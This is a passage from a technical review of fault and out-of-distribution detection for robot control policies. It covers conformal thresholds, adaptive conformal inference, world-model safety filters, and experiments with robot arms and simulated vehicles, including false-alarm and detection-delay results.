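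### Alarms in time to prevent an accident

An alarm that comes after the accident is useless even if its delay is short. In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) tested PEDM on a simulated robot arm that picks up a box and moves it to a target. The trained policy succeeded in 99 of 100 normal episodes. They then ran 100 episodes with each of five changes: making the box twice as large in each dimension, making it 20 times heavier, replacing it with a sphere, placing it near the edge of the table, and setting it moving. They counted it as an accident if the box fell to the floor or dropped onto the table from more than 10 cm.

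PEDM distinguished altered steps from normal ones with an average AUC of 0.90. Haider and colleagues set the alarm threshold at the 99th percentile of scores on held-out normal data. They replayed each accident, freezing the arm at earlier and earlier steps until they found the last step at which freezing would still have prevented the accident. An alarm counted as a success only if it came by that step.

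| Change | AUC | Accidents | Preventable by freezing | Share caught in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger box | 0.99 | 52 | 51 | 98% |
| Heavier box | 0.78 | 30 | 30 | 43% |
| Sphere | 0.98 | 36 | 32 | 81% |
| Box near the edge | 0.77 | 12 | 11 | 75% |
| Moving box | 0.98 | 68 | 27 | 29% |

The AUC for the moving box is almost the same as for the sphere, but the alarm came in time far less often for the box. The AUC gives equal weight to every step of an altered run, including those after it is too late to prevent the accident. For the moving box, freezing had to begin about 20 steps before the accident on average.

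The average false-positive rate, which counts alarms in altered runs where no preventable accident followed, was 81%. This differs from the false-alarm rate used so far, because some of these alarms correctly detected a change. With the larger box, for instance, PEDM raised an alarm in 98% of the harmless runs, and the box had changed in all of them. Whether such alarms are a nuisance depends on whether the operator wants to hear about every change or only about dangerous ones. A next-state score measures how unexpected a transition is, and a harmless change can be as unexpected as a harmful one.

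### Fifteen detectors at the same false-alarm rate

In November 2026, Mittag and colleagues repeated the matched-time comparison with fifteen detectors in six environments, including three simulated walking or running robots and a simplified version of the video game Breakout. They trained ten policies in each environment and used separate sets of normal runs for each policy: 30 runs for training the detectors, 20 for measuring how normal scores change over a run, 20 for setting thresholds and 20 for testing. The detectors did not include RIQN or COTD, so the study provides no evidence on Danesh and Fern's false-alarm problem or on COTD's guarantee.

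The study's own detector, ACTI, uses two networks. One predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the other works backwards from the next state and action to the current state. ACTI takes the difference i between the log-probabilities that the two networks give to a transition. It then compares this difference with normal runs at the same time step t:

zₜ = |iₜ − μₜ| / σₜ

Here μₜ and σₜ are the mean and standard deviation of i at step t in normal runs. The final score is the average of z over the last 20 steps.

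ACTI had the best average AUC, 0.958, against 0.917 for PEDM. The gap was widest for the weakest faults, at 0.923 against 0.827. Mittag and colleagues then varied ACTI's parts one at a time:

| Change to the detector | Effect on AUC | Effect on mean delay |
|---|---|---|
| Average over 20 steps instead of using one | +0.040 | 4.0 steps longer |
| Separate normal profile for each time step | +0.009 | 16.4 steps shorter |
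| Action as an input | +0.010 | 6.4 steps shorter |
| Backward network added | −0.002, not significant | 2.2 steps longer |

The backward network, which was the original idea, did not help. Mittag and colleagues recommend leaving it out, which makes ACTI an ordinary dynamics model with a well-adjusted score. The profile for each time step barely changed the AUC but shortened the delay more than anything else. This fits the earlier result on drifting scores. If scores are normally higher late in a run, a single threshold has to be too high for the early part. Matched-time AUC does not show this problem because it only compares scores from the same step.

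In an early trial with one policy and ordinary comparison within runs, the benefit of the action input appeared to be 0.09, nine times the corrected figure. The corrected benefit is small, but it probably understates how much the action input would help on a machine whose policy may change, because the policies here were almost deterministic and the study never replaced one with another.

#### The realised false-alarm rate

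For all detectors except one, the threshold was the 95th percentile of the detector's scores on 20 normal runs set aside for this purpose. On the test runs, these detectors raised false alarms on 4.7% to 5.1% of steps, close to the nominal 5%. With this threshold, PEDM's mean delay was 12.5 steps, compared with 272 in July. The environments and faults differ, but much of the improvement presumably comes from the threshold.

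Short delays are easy to achieve with a 5% false-alarm rate per step, since an alarm that went off at random at that rate would take only about 20 steps. PEDM's 12.5 steps and ACTI's 11.1 seem like modest improvements on that. A CUSUM detector with the same false-alarm rate took 182 steps on average, much longer than the random alarm, which suggests that its alarms came in long clusters.

DEXTER+C, the exception, adds up DEXTER's scores over time and takes its threshold from the highest total in each normal run. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced it, reports that it needs significantly fewer steps to detect a change. In the November study it was much slower than plain DEXTER, at 132 steps against 46. However, DEXTER+C was held to a much stricter standard for false alarms, even though its false-alarm rate of 4.2% is close to DEXTER's 4.9%.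 A threshold on run maxima confines false alarms to a small share of runs, while a threshold on single steps lets them occur in almost any run. If both methods had the same false-alarm rate per run, DEXTER+C might well be faster.

If the 20 calibration runs and one new run are exchangeable and equally long, a threshold at the 95th percentile of the calibration scores guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most 9.5% per step on average, rather than 5%. Each of the 21 runs is equally likely to be the new one, so a random step from the new run exceeds the 90.5th percentile of all 21 runs' pooled scores with probability at most 9.5%. Replacing the new run's scores with infinity can only raise this pooled percentile, and makes it equal to the 95th percentile of the calibration scores, since 0.95 × 20/21 is 0.905. The threshold is therefore at least as high as the original pooled percentile, so the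 9.5% bound still holds. Guaranteeing 5% would require the 99.75th percentile of the calibration scores.

The measured average was much better than this worst case, but an average over 60 policies doesn't show how much they varied. The confidence interval was 4.6% to 5.2% for PEDM and 4.6% to 5.5% for ACTI. These widths imply that a single policy's rate typically differed from the average by one or two percentage points. Part of this difference is measurement error, because each rate comes from only 20 test runs.

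#### Which faults the average covers

Mittag and colleagues chose the strength of each fault before running any detector, by measuring how much it altered the runs. They dropped a fault from an environment if its effect was unstable or did not grow with the strength setting. Of 54 combinations of fault and environment, 39 passed. The main averages use only the four faults that passed in every environment: sensor noise, readings that drop to zero, a sudden shift in all readings, and a stuck actuator. Selecting faults without using the detectors protects the comparison from bias towards any of them, but three of the four faults change the recorded sensor data, and none alters how the machine responds to the action it carries out.

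Where the study did include changes in the dynamics, they were harder to detect. In LunarLander, ACTI's AUC was 0.934 on the four common faults but 0.805 when every movement was scaled up, and PEDM's fell from 0.885 to 0.790. In Acrobot, when the dynamics changed for only one kind of action, no detector's AUC exceeded 0.65.

AUCs from different papers are also hard to compare. In LunarLander alone, PEDM scored 0.65 in Prashant and colleagues' tests of altered environments, 0.87 in the July benchmark and 0.89 on the four common faults in November. These tests differed in the mix and strength of faults and in the choice of normal steps.

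### Testing a guarantee in simulation

One simulated counterexample would be enough to refute COTD's claimed guarantee. To look for one, a researcher would only need to fix δ, inject a fault that makes the errors smaller, and count the alarms.

In Mittag and colleagues' study, every normal run started afresh under a frozen policy, in a simulator whose settings did not change. This made the runs exchangeable by construction, so a false-alarm rate near 5% mainly confirms that the software works and that the researchers kept their data sets separate. The experiment does not test whether a deployed machine would produce exchangeable runs, which the conformal guarantee requires.

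The number of runs limits what a test can show about rare events. If an alarm stays silent through 20 normal runs, its false-alarm rate per run could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 silent runs, which are easy to generate in simulation.

The same is true of a change of policy. Mittag and colleagues trained ten policies in each environment but calibrated every detector on the policy it would monitor. Measuring the false alarms of a detector calibrated on one policy when it monitors the other nine would directly test how much a stated coverage level depends on the policy. This would need little new computation because the policies are already trained.

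Detection rates have no comparable remedy, because they hold only for the injected faults. In these benchmarks, faults occur one at a time, each starting at a fixed step, and most start abruptly. The normal runs are just as artificial. The simulated walking robots have small random disturbances at a level the researchers chose, but none of the six environments has a battery that runs down or a motor that warms up over the day.

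## Robot experiments: thresholds fixed beforehand and thresholds that adapt

Many real robots observe the world through cameras. A pair of 256 × 256 colour images contains almost 400,000 numbers, and a passing shadow can change thousands of them without affecting the robot's motion. Researchers therefore usually compress the images and predict the next state in compressed form.

### Predicting a compressed state

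The compressed state is a list of numbers called the *latent state*. A *world model*, in these experiments, consists of an encoder, which computes the latent state from images, and a dynamics model, which predicts the next latent state. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, use 1,536 numbers for a robot arm. At each step the dynamics model predicts a latent state ẑₜ, and the encoder combines this prediction with the new images to give the latent state zₜ. The distance between them,

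eₜ = ‖zₜ − ẑₜ‖,

corresponds to the distance between the cart's predicted and actual positions.

The error can be small even when the dynamics have changed. The encoder receives the prediction as an input, so zₜ may stay close to ẑₜ even when the images don't support the prediction. The encoder may also discard information that matters. If the cart's encoder gave smooth and rough floor the same latent state, a monitor that used only that state could not distinguish them.

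Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measure how many safe actions a monitor must refuse because of such losses. They sort recorded transitions into cells of similar latent states and actions, then calculate the share of safe transitions that are in a cell with an unsafe one. A monitor that makes one decision per cell has to refuse the whole cell to block an unsafe action in it. To block every unsafe action, it must therefore refuse at least that share of the safe ones. In a navigation task, a separate encoder trained only on safety labels mixed safe and unsafe transitions least, and the monitor built on it refused the fewest safe actions.

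Most of the robot experiments test *safety filters*, which check each action before the robot takes it. A filter uses a learned safety value:

V(z) = min( l(z), maxₐ V(z′) )

l(z) is negative when the robot has failed, and z′ is the predicted latent state after action a. V(z) is the lowest value of l that the robot will reach even if it always acts as safely as possible. If V(z′) is above a small margin, the robot takes the action its task policy proposed. Otherwise, it follows a fallback policy.

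V inherits the world model's mistakes. In an example by Seo and colleagues, the training data included no examples of a car driving into a certain hazard. When a planned route led into that hazard, the world model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place.

### A fixed threshold on disagreement

Seo and colleagues' filter steers the robot away from transitions that the world model had too little data to learn. Five small networks each predict a Gaussian distribution for the next latent state, and the score is how much they disagree:

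D(z, a) = H(the average of the five distributions) − the average of their five values of H

H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. If all five networks predict the same distribution, D is zero, however wide that distribution is. On familiar rough floor, five networks for the cart would all predict a spread of about 2 cm, and D would be near zero. On a patch of tile crossed only three times in training, their predictions would probably differ.

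The filter computes D before the robot acts, so D does not depend on the observed next state. Its threshold limits disagreement and does not give a prediction region.

Seo and colleagues calibrate the threshold on whole runs. They found that using the largest disagreement in each run made the threshold too high, because the disagreement is noisy. Instead, for each held-out normal run, they find the disagreement that only a share α_trans of its steps exceed. The threshold is the usual conformal quantile of these values across runs, at level 1 − α_cal. If runs are exchangeable, at least a share 1 − α_cal of new normal runs have no more than a share α_trans of their steps above the threshold.

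One experiment used a robot arm playing Jenga, a game of pulling blocks out of a tower, with 30 calibration runs. The target allowed up to 10% of the images in a normal run to exceed the threshold, and up to 10% of normal runs to break that limit. At 15 images per second, a normal run could exceed the threshold an average of 1.5 times a second and stay within the limit. With only 30 independent runs, about 4% of calibration sets would let more than 20% of normal runs break the limit.

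When the disagreement for a proposed action exceeds the threshold, the fallback policy takes over. Seo and colleagues also describe having the robot halt and ask for help if the fallback action's disagreement is above the threshold too. In their demonstrations, recolouring one Jenga block did not stop the robot, but larger changes to the image did.

#### Results in simulation and on a real arm

Seo and colleagues simulated a Franka arm, a common research robot, which had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. They tested each method from 1,000 starting positions. They also ran a harder version with different block sizes, weights and friction.

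| Blocks | Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Normal | Known hazards only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Normal | Known hazards and disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Altered | None | 48% | 52% | 0% | 0% |
| Altered | Known hazards only | 51% | 49% | 0% | 16% |
| Altered | Known hazards and disagreement | 64% | 22% | 14% | 40% |

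The filter more than halved the failures with altered blocks, but its intervention rate would be a poor alarm for changed dynamics. When the blocks changed, the share of steps it overrode rose only from 38% to 40%, and with a second task policy it fell from 38% to 22%.

On a real Franka arm, Seo and colleagues replayed the recorded actions of 50 runs in which the Jenga tower had collapsed. The tower still collapsed in 82% of the replays with the filter for known hazards, but in 8% with the disagreement score added. The test included no successful runs, so it does not measure needless interventions.

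### A threshold that learns from each miss

A fixed threshold is only as good as the match between the calibration runs and the current one. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop this requirement by changing the requested miss rate after every step:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, α is the target long-run miss rate, and γ is the step size. The next prediction region uses αₜ₊₁ in place of α.

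Suppose the cart's designer sets both α and γ to 0.05. A miss lowers αₜ by 0.0475 and a hit raises it by 0.0025, so 19 hits cancel one miss. When the cart is on smooth floor with αₜ = 0.05, its interval is ±1.96 cm. One miss lowers αₜ to 0.0025 and widens the interval to about ±3.02 cm. A second miss on the next step makes αₜ negative, and the interval includes every position for the next 18 steps.

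The proof that the long-run miss rate approaches α takes three lines:

1. When αₜ is below 0, the region includes everything, so a miss is impossible and αₜ rises. When αₜ is above 1, the region is empty, so a miss is certain and αₜ falls. A single update is smaller than γ, so αₜ always stays between −γ and 1 + γ.
2. Adding up the updates over T steps gives αT₊₁ = α₁ + γ(Tα − number of misses).
3. The average miss rate therefore differs from α by exactly (α₁ − αT₊₁)/(γT). By line 1, the size of this difference is at most (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT).

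For the cart over 500 steps, with α₁ = 0.05, this limit is 1/(0.05 × 500), or 4 percentage points, so the average miss rate must lie between 1% and 9%. Line 3 gives a tighter upper limit. Since αT₊₁ is at least −0.05, the cart can have at most 27 misses in its first 500 steps, or 5.4%.

The proof uses no probabilities and does not assume exchangeability. It holds even if the steps are correlated, the designer installs a new policy, or the policy responds to the intervals. It is therefore the strongest statement about coverage in a closed loop, but it guarantees very little about any particular step. For example, a useless rule that accepted every position on 19 of every 20 steps and no position on the twentieth would miss on exactly 5% of steps for any machine.

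Bounds for shorter periods need more assumptions or a different method. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) notes that the short-term bound in the 2021 paper requires a shift of known size, data from a hidden Markov model and a prediction model that is never refitted. Its own method requires none of these.

A smaller step size gives steadier intervals but a looser general bound. With the 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used in their experiments, the bound for the cart over 500 steps would be 38 percentage points instead of 4.

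### Why an adaptive interval makes a poor alarm

With a fixed interval of ±1.96 cm, a worn bearing that doubles the spread raises the miss rate from 5% to 33%. The adaptive rule guarantees at most 27 misses in the first 500 steps whether or not the cart is faulty, so staying within that limit is not evidence that the cart works.

The effect is easiest to calculate for a simpler rule that adjusts the half-width q directly:

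qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + η(errₜ − α)

If η is 0.2 cm, each miss widens the interval by 0.19 cm on each side and each hit narrows it by 0.01 cm. When the bearing wears out, the half-width grows from about 2 cm to about 4 cm, getting halfway there in roughly 30 steps. The miss rate then returns to 5%, although the bearing is still worn.

The adaptive interval's misses provide little evidence of the fault. Summing the updates shows that the number of misses beyond the normal 5% equals the total change in half-width divided by η, here 1.96/0.2, or about 10 in total. The fixed interval would produce about 28 extra misses in every 100 steps for as long as the fault lasted.

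A CUSUM alarm on misses can still catch a sudden fault if it sounds before the interval has widened much, but gradual wear is harder to catch. If the spread doubles over 10,000 steps, the same 10 extra misses occur across all of them, so the average miss rate is 5.1%.

Gibbs and Candès tested their adaptive method by predicting the daily volatility of share prices, with a target coverage of 90%. During the 2008 financial crisis, a fixed threshold failed to cover the volatility of shares in the American mortgage company Fannie Mae, while the adaptive method kept its coverage near 90%. A forecaster wants that steady coverage, but someone who watched only the adaptive method's misses would have seen no sign of the crisis.

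An alarm built on an adaptive interval therefore has to monitor the interval's width. The designer could calibrate a limit on the width by episode, but a new policy that takes the robot over rough floor more often would also set off this alarm. Alternatively, the designer could keep a second, fixed threshold for the alarm and use the adaptive interval only for control.

### An early controller that used the width

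In *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts*, Huang, Sharma and colleagues (2023) gave the controller the adaptive interval width. On a simulated motorway with 50 other cars, a network forecast how close the nearest car would be three steps later. The controller added the current width to this forecast and switched from a fast policy to a cautious one when the total passed a limit.

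They trained the forecaster and the policies at speeds of 20 to 30 metres per second, then also tested them with higher top speeds. A run lasted until a collision or for 40 seconds. The table gives the average length of a run in seconds:

| Controller | Top speed 30 m/s | Top speed 40 m/s | Top speed 50 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast policy alone | 33.6 | 19.4 | 13.3 |
| Learned policy, forecast only | 32.7 | 19.4 | 20.3 |
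| Learned policy, forecast and width | 32.2 | 25.0 | 20.1 |
| Switching on forecast and width | 38.7 | 37.8 | 34.9 |

Switching made runs much longer, partly because the car drove at about 24 metres per second instead of 35, with a top speed of 40. Huang and colleagues' comparison of the adaptive width with other uncertainty measures is fairer, because they varied the switching limit for each. At the same collision frequency, the adaptive width allowed higher speeds than the other measures.

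The policy trained with the width as an input gained little from it. Huang and colleagues suggest that the width was always small during training, so the policy never learned what to do when it was large. The same problem could affect any controller that learns to use an alarm signal from normal data alone.

They also tested the switching rule on a four-legged robot that estimated its position with a camera. The camera's software could lose track of the position when the robot moved fast, so the controller slowed down when the forecast and the width indicated a likely tracking error. The robot followed a triangle, a rectangle and a hexagon. Using both the forecast and the width, it generally followed them more accurately than with the forecast alone, but usually took slightly longer. The results are encouraging, but the evidence is limited because the robot ran each path only three times.

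### Regions around predicted latent states

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, combine the adaptive threshold with a world model. Unlike Seo and colleagues, they use the observed error eₜ as the score. At each step their filter works as follows:

1. The encoder computes the new latent state, and the filter adds the latest error to its record.
2. The adaptive rule turns the recorded errors into a radius q.
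3. The world model predicts the next latent state under the proposed action.
4. The filter searches all latent states within that radius of the prediction for the lowest safety value. If it is at or below the margin, the fallback policy takes over.

A large radius can include latent states that correspond to no physical state, so the filter caps the radius at q_max. Cao and Bansal set this cap with the same two-level calibration that Seo and colleagues used for disagreement. For each normal run, they find the error that only a fraction α_traj of steps exceed, then take the 1 − α_cal quantile of these values across runs.

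#### What the theorem covers

Write γ for the step size, as before. The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − α_cal, the share of steps on which the latent state falls outside the region is at most

α + α_traj + (max(α, 1 − α) + γ)/(γT).

The proof uses the fact that an error larger than the capped radius must exceed either the adaptive radius or the cap. For any data, the adaptive bound limits the share of errors that exceed the adaptive radius. The calibration limits the share that exceed the cap to α_traj, but only if the new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs.

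With the real-robot settings (α = 0.2, γ = 0.05, and both calibration shares 0.25), a 10-second run has 150 steps. If runs are exchangeable, the theorem guarantees that in at least 75% of them, the latent state is outside the region on at most 56% of steps. This limit is very weak, and a fault breaks the exchangeability assumption. If every error exceeds the cap, the latent state is outside the region on every step, however large the adaptive radius grows.

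Interventions can also break exchangeability. Cao and Bansal point out that a filtered run contains recovery actions, which the calibration runs may lack.

The cap q_max would also work as an alarm threshold, though Cao and Bansal do not test it as one. If an alarm sounded whenever more than a share α_traj of a run's steps exceeded q_max, at most a share α_cal of exchangeable normal runs would trigger it. The cap does not adapt, so a lasting fault could not silence the alarm by raising the threshold.

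#### The slippery car

Cao and Bansal tested the filter on a simulated car that had to avoid obstacles. They trained the world model on 1,500 normal runs, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. When the car entered the zone, the latent error rose sharply. The region grew, the lowest safety value in it fell, and the fallback policy steered the car clear of the obstacle.

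Seo and colleagues' filter failed to prevent the car from crashing. The disagreement score stayed below its threshold until the collision, and a map of the score over many positions and headings showed no visible difference between the slippery zone and the rest of the floor. The networks were all trained on data without slipping, so they made the same mistake, as in Yu and colleagues' steering test. Seo and colleagues warn that a transition can count as familiar even when the prediction for it is wrong.

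The same failure occurred in a driving simulator, where *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap* (2026) used ensemble disagreement to detect obstacles that the world model had lost from its predictions. The AUC was 0.52, barely above chance.

The car also crashed under a second adaptive method, from *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026). This method adapts the filter's threshold according to how far the estimated safety value exceeds the value calculated one step later. Both values come from the same world model, so they can agree even when both are wrong about the car. In the slippery zone, this excess stayed at zero for several steps.

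Observed error reveals the slippery zone only after the car has moved in it. In this test the car had enough room to recover, but it might not have if it had entered the zone right beside the obstacle.

#### Results with a robot arm

In a simulated task, a Franka arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Under normal conditions, Cao and Bansal's filter had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the other filters. Cao and Bansal then created mismatches by changing the world model's time step or feeding it images from two or four steps earlier. With these mismatches, their filter had the highest success rate, but Seo and colleagues' filter had the fewest failures, partly because it overrode the task policy so often that the arm stalled without finishing the task.

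Cao and Bansal had a real Franka arm throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed recorded actions under three conditions: normal throws, throws with a sudden jerk, and throws in which the world model received images ten steps (two thirds of a second) late. For each condition they had 20 throws that had originally failed and 20 that had succeeded. They ran each of these 120 throws with four filters, for 480 runs in total.

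Under normal conditions, all four filters rescued many of the throws that would otherwise have failed. When there was a sudden jerk, Cao and Bansal's filter and Seo and colleagues' filter kept a high rescue rate, while the other two prevented few failures. When images arrived late, Cao and Bansal's filter rescued twice as many throws as the next best. This supports using observed error, because late images can look just like the ones an ensemble was trained on.

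The search for the worst latent state raised the total computing time from about 18 to 40 milliseconds per step. The robot runs at 15 steps per second, so it has 67 milliseconds available for each step.

### Failures avoided and faults detected

A lower failure count can come from better detection, a better fallback policy, or more frequent interventions. For example, a filter could prevent every dropped tomato by freezing the arm at every step. Cao and Bansal partly control for this by replaying the successful throws as well, but a needless intervention counts against a filter only if it spoils the throw, so the results do not give a false-alarm rate or a detection rate.

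Each condition also had only 20 failed throws, so "half as many rescues" is a difference of at most 10 throws. If a filter rescued 10 of the 20, the 95% confidence interval for its true rescue rate would be about 27% to 73%.

Other robot studies measure detection directly. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* includes a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into place. The test used 512 normal runs and 2,048 failed ones, half with reduced or no friction and half with a recoloured block. The world model's uncertainty estimate was generally higher in the altered runs, including those with altered friction. This differs from the result for the slippery car, perhaps because this world model receives a window of past states and actions, so the unusual motion soon becomes part of its input.

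*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) counts false alarms per run on successful runs and detections per run on failed ones, and times each alarm from the start of the failure. These are the quantities an operator needs. The paper's samples are also small, with 19 calibration runs per task and, on the real robot, 10 failed runs for each type of failure.

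Conformal prediction can also limit missed hazards if the designer has examples of them. Mootz and colleagues calibrate on unsafe transitions instead of normal ones, and set the threshold so that the filter accepts a new hazard with probability at most δ. For δ = 5%, this requires at least 19 recorded hazards. The guarantee covers only hazards exchangeable with the recorded ones, and it doesn't limit how many safe actions the filter rejects.

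Good detection does not show that the response helps. *RESCUE* (2026) restores a robot and its policy to saved states and measures whether the robot can recover under different actions. It argues that researchers should evaluate a monitor together with the intervention it triggers. Replaying a recorded failure allows a similar comparison, since the outcome without the filter is known. But the recorded actions do not respond to an intervention, so a replay cannot reproduce the stalling that Cao and Bansal saw in simulation.

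Once a filter intervenes, the monitor's next data come from the fallback policy. Suppose the worn bearing has widened the cart's interval to ±3.92 cm, and the fallback policy parks the cart. A parked cart is easy to predict, so every step is a hit and narrows the interval by 0.01 cm. After 200 steps the interval is back to ±1.92 cm, and an alarm based on its width would no longer indicate a fault. The designer can prevent this by pausing the updates while the fallback policy is in control and keeping the alarm on until someone has inspected the bearing.
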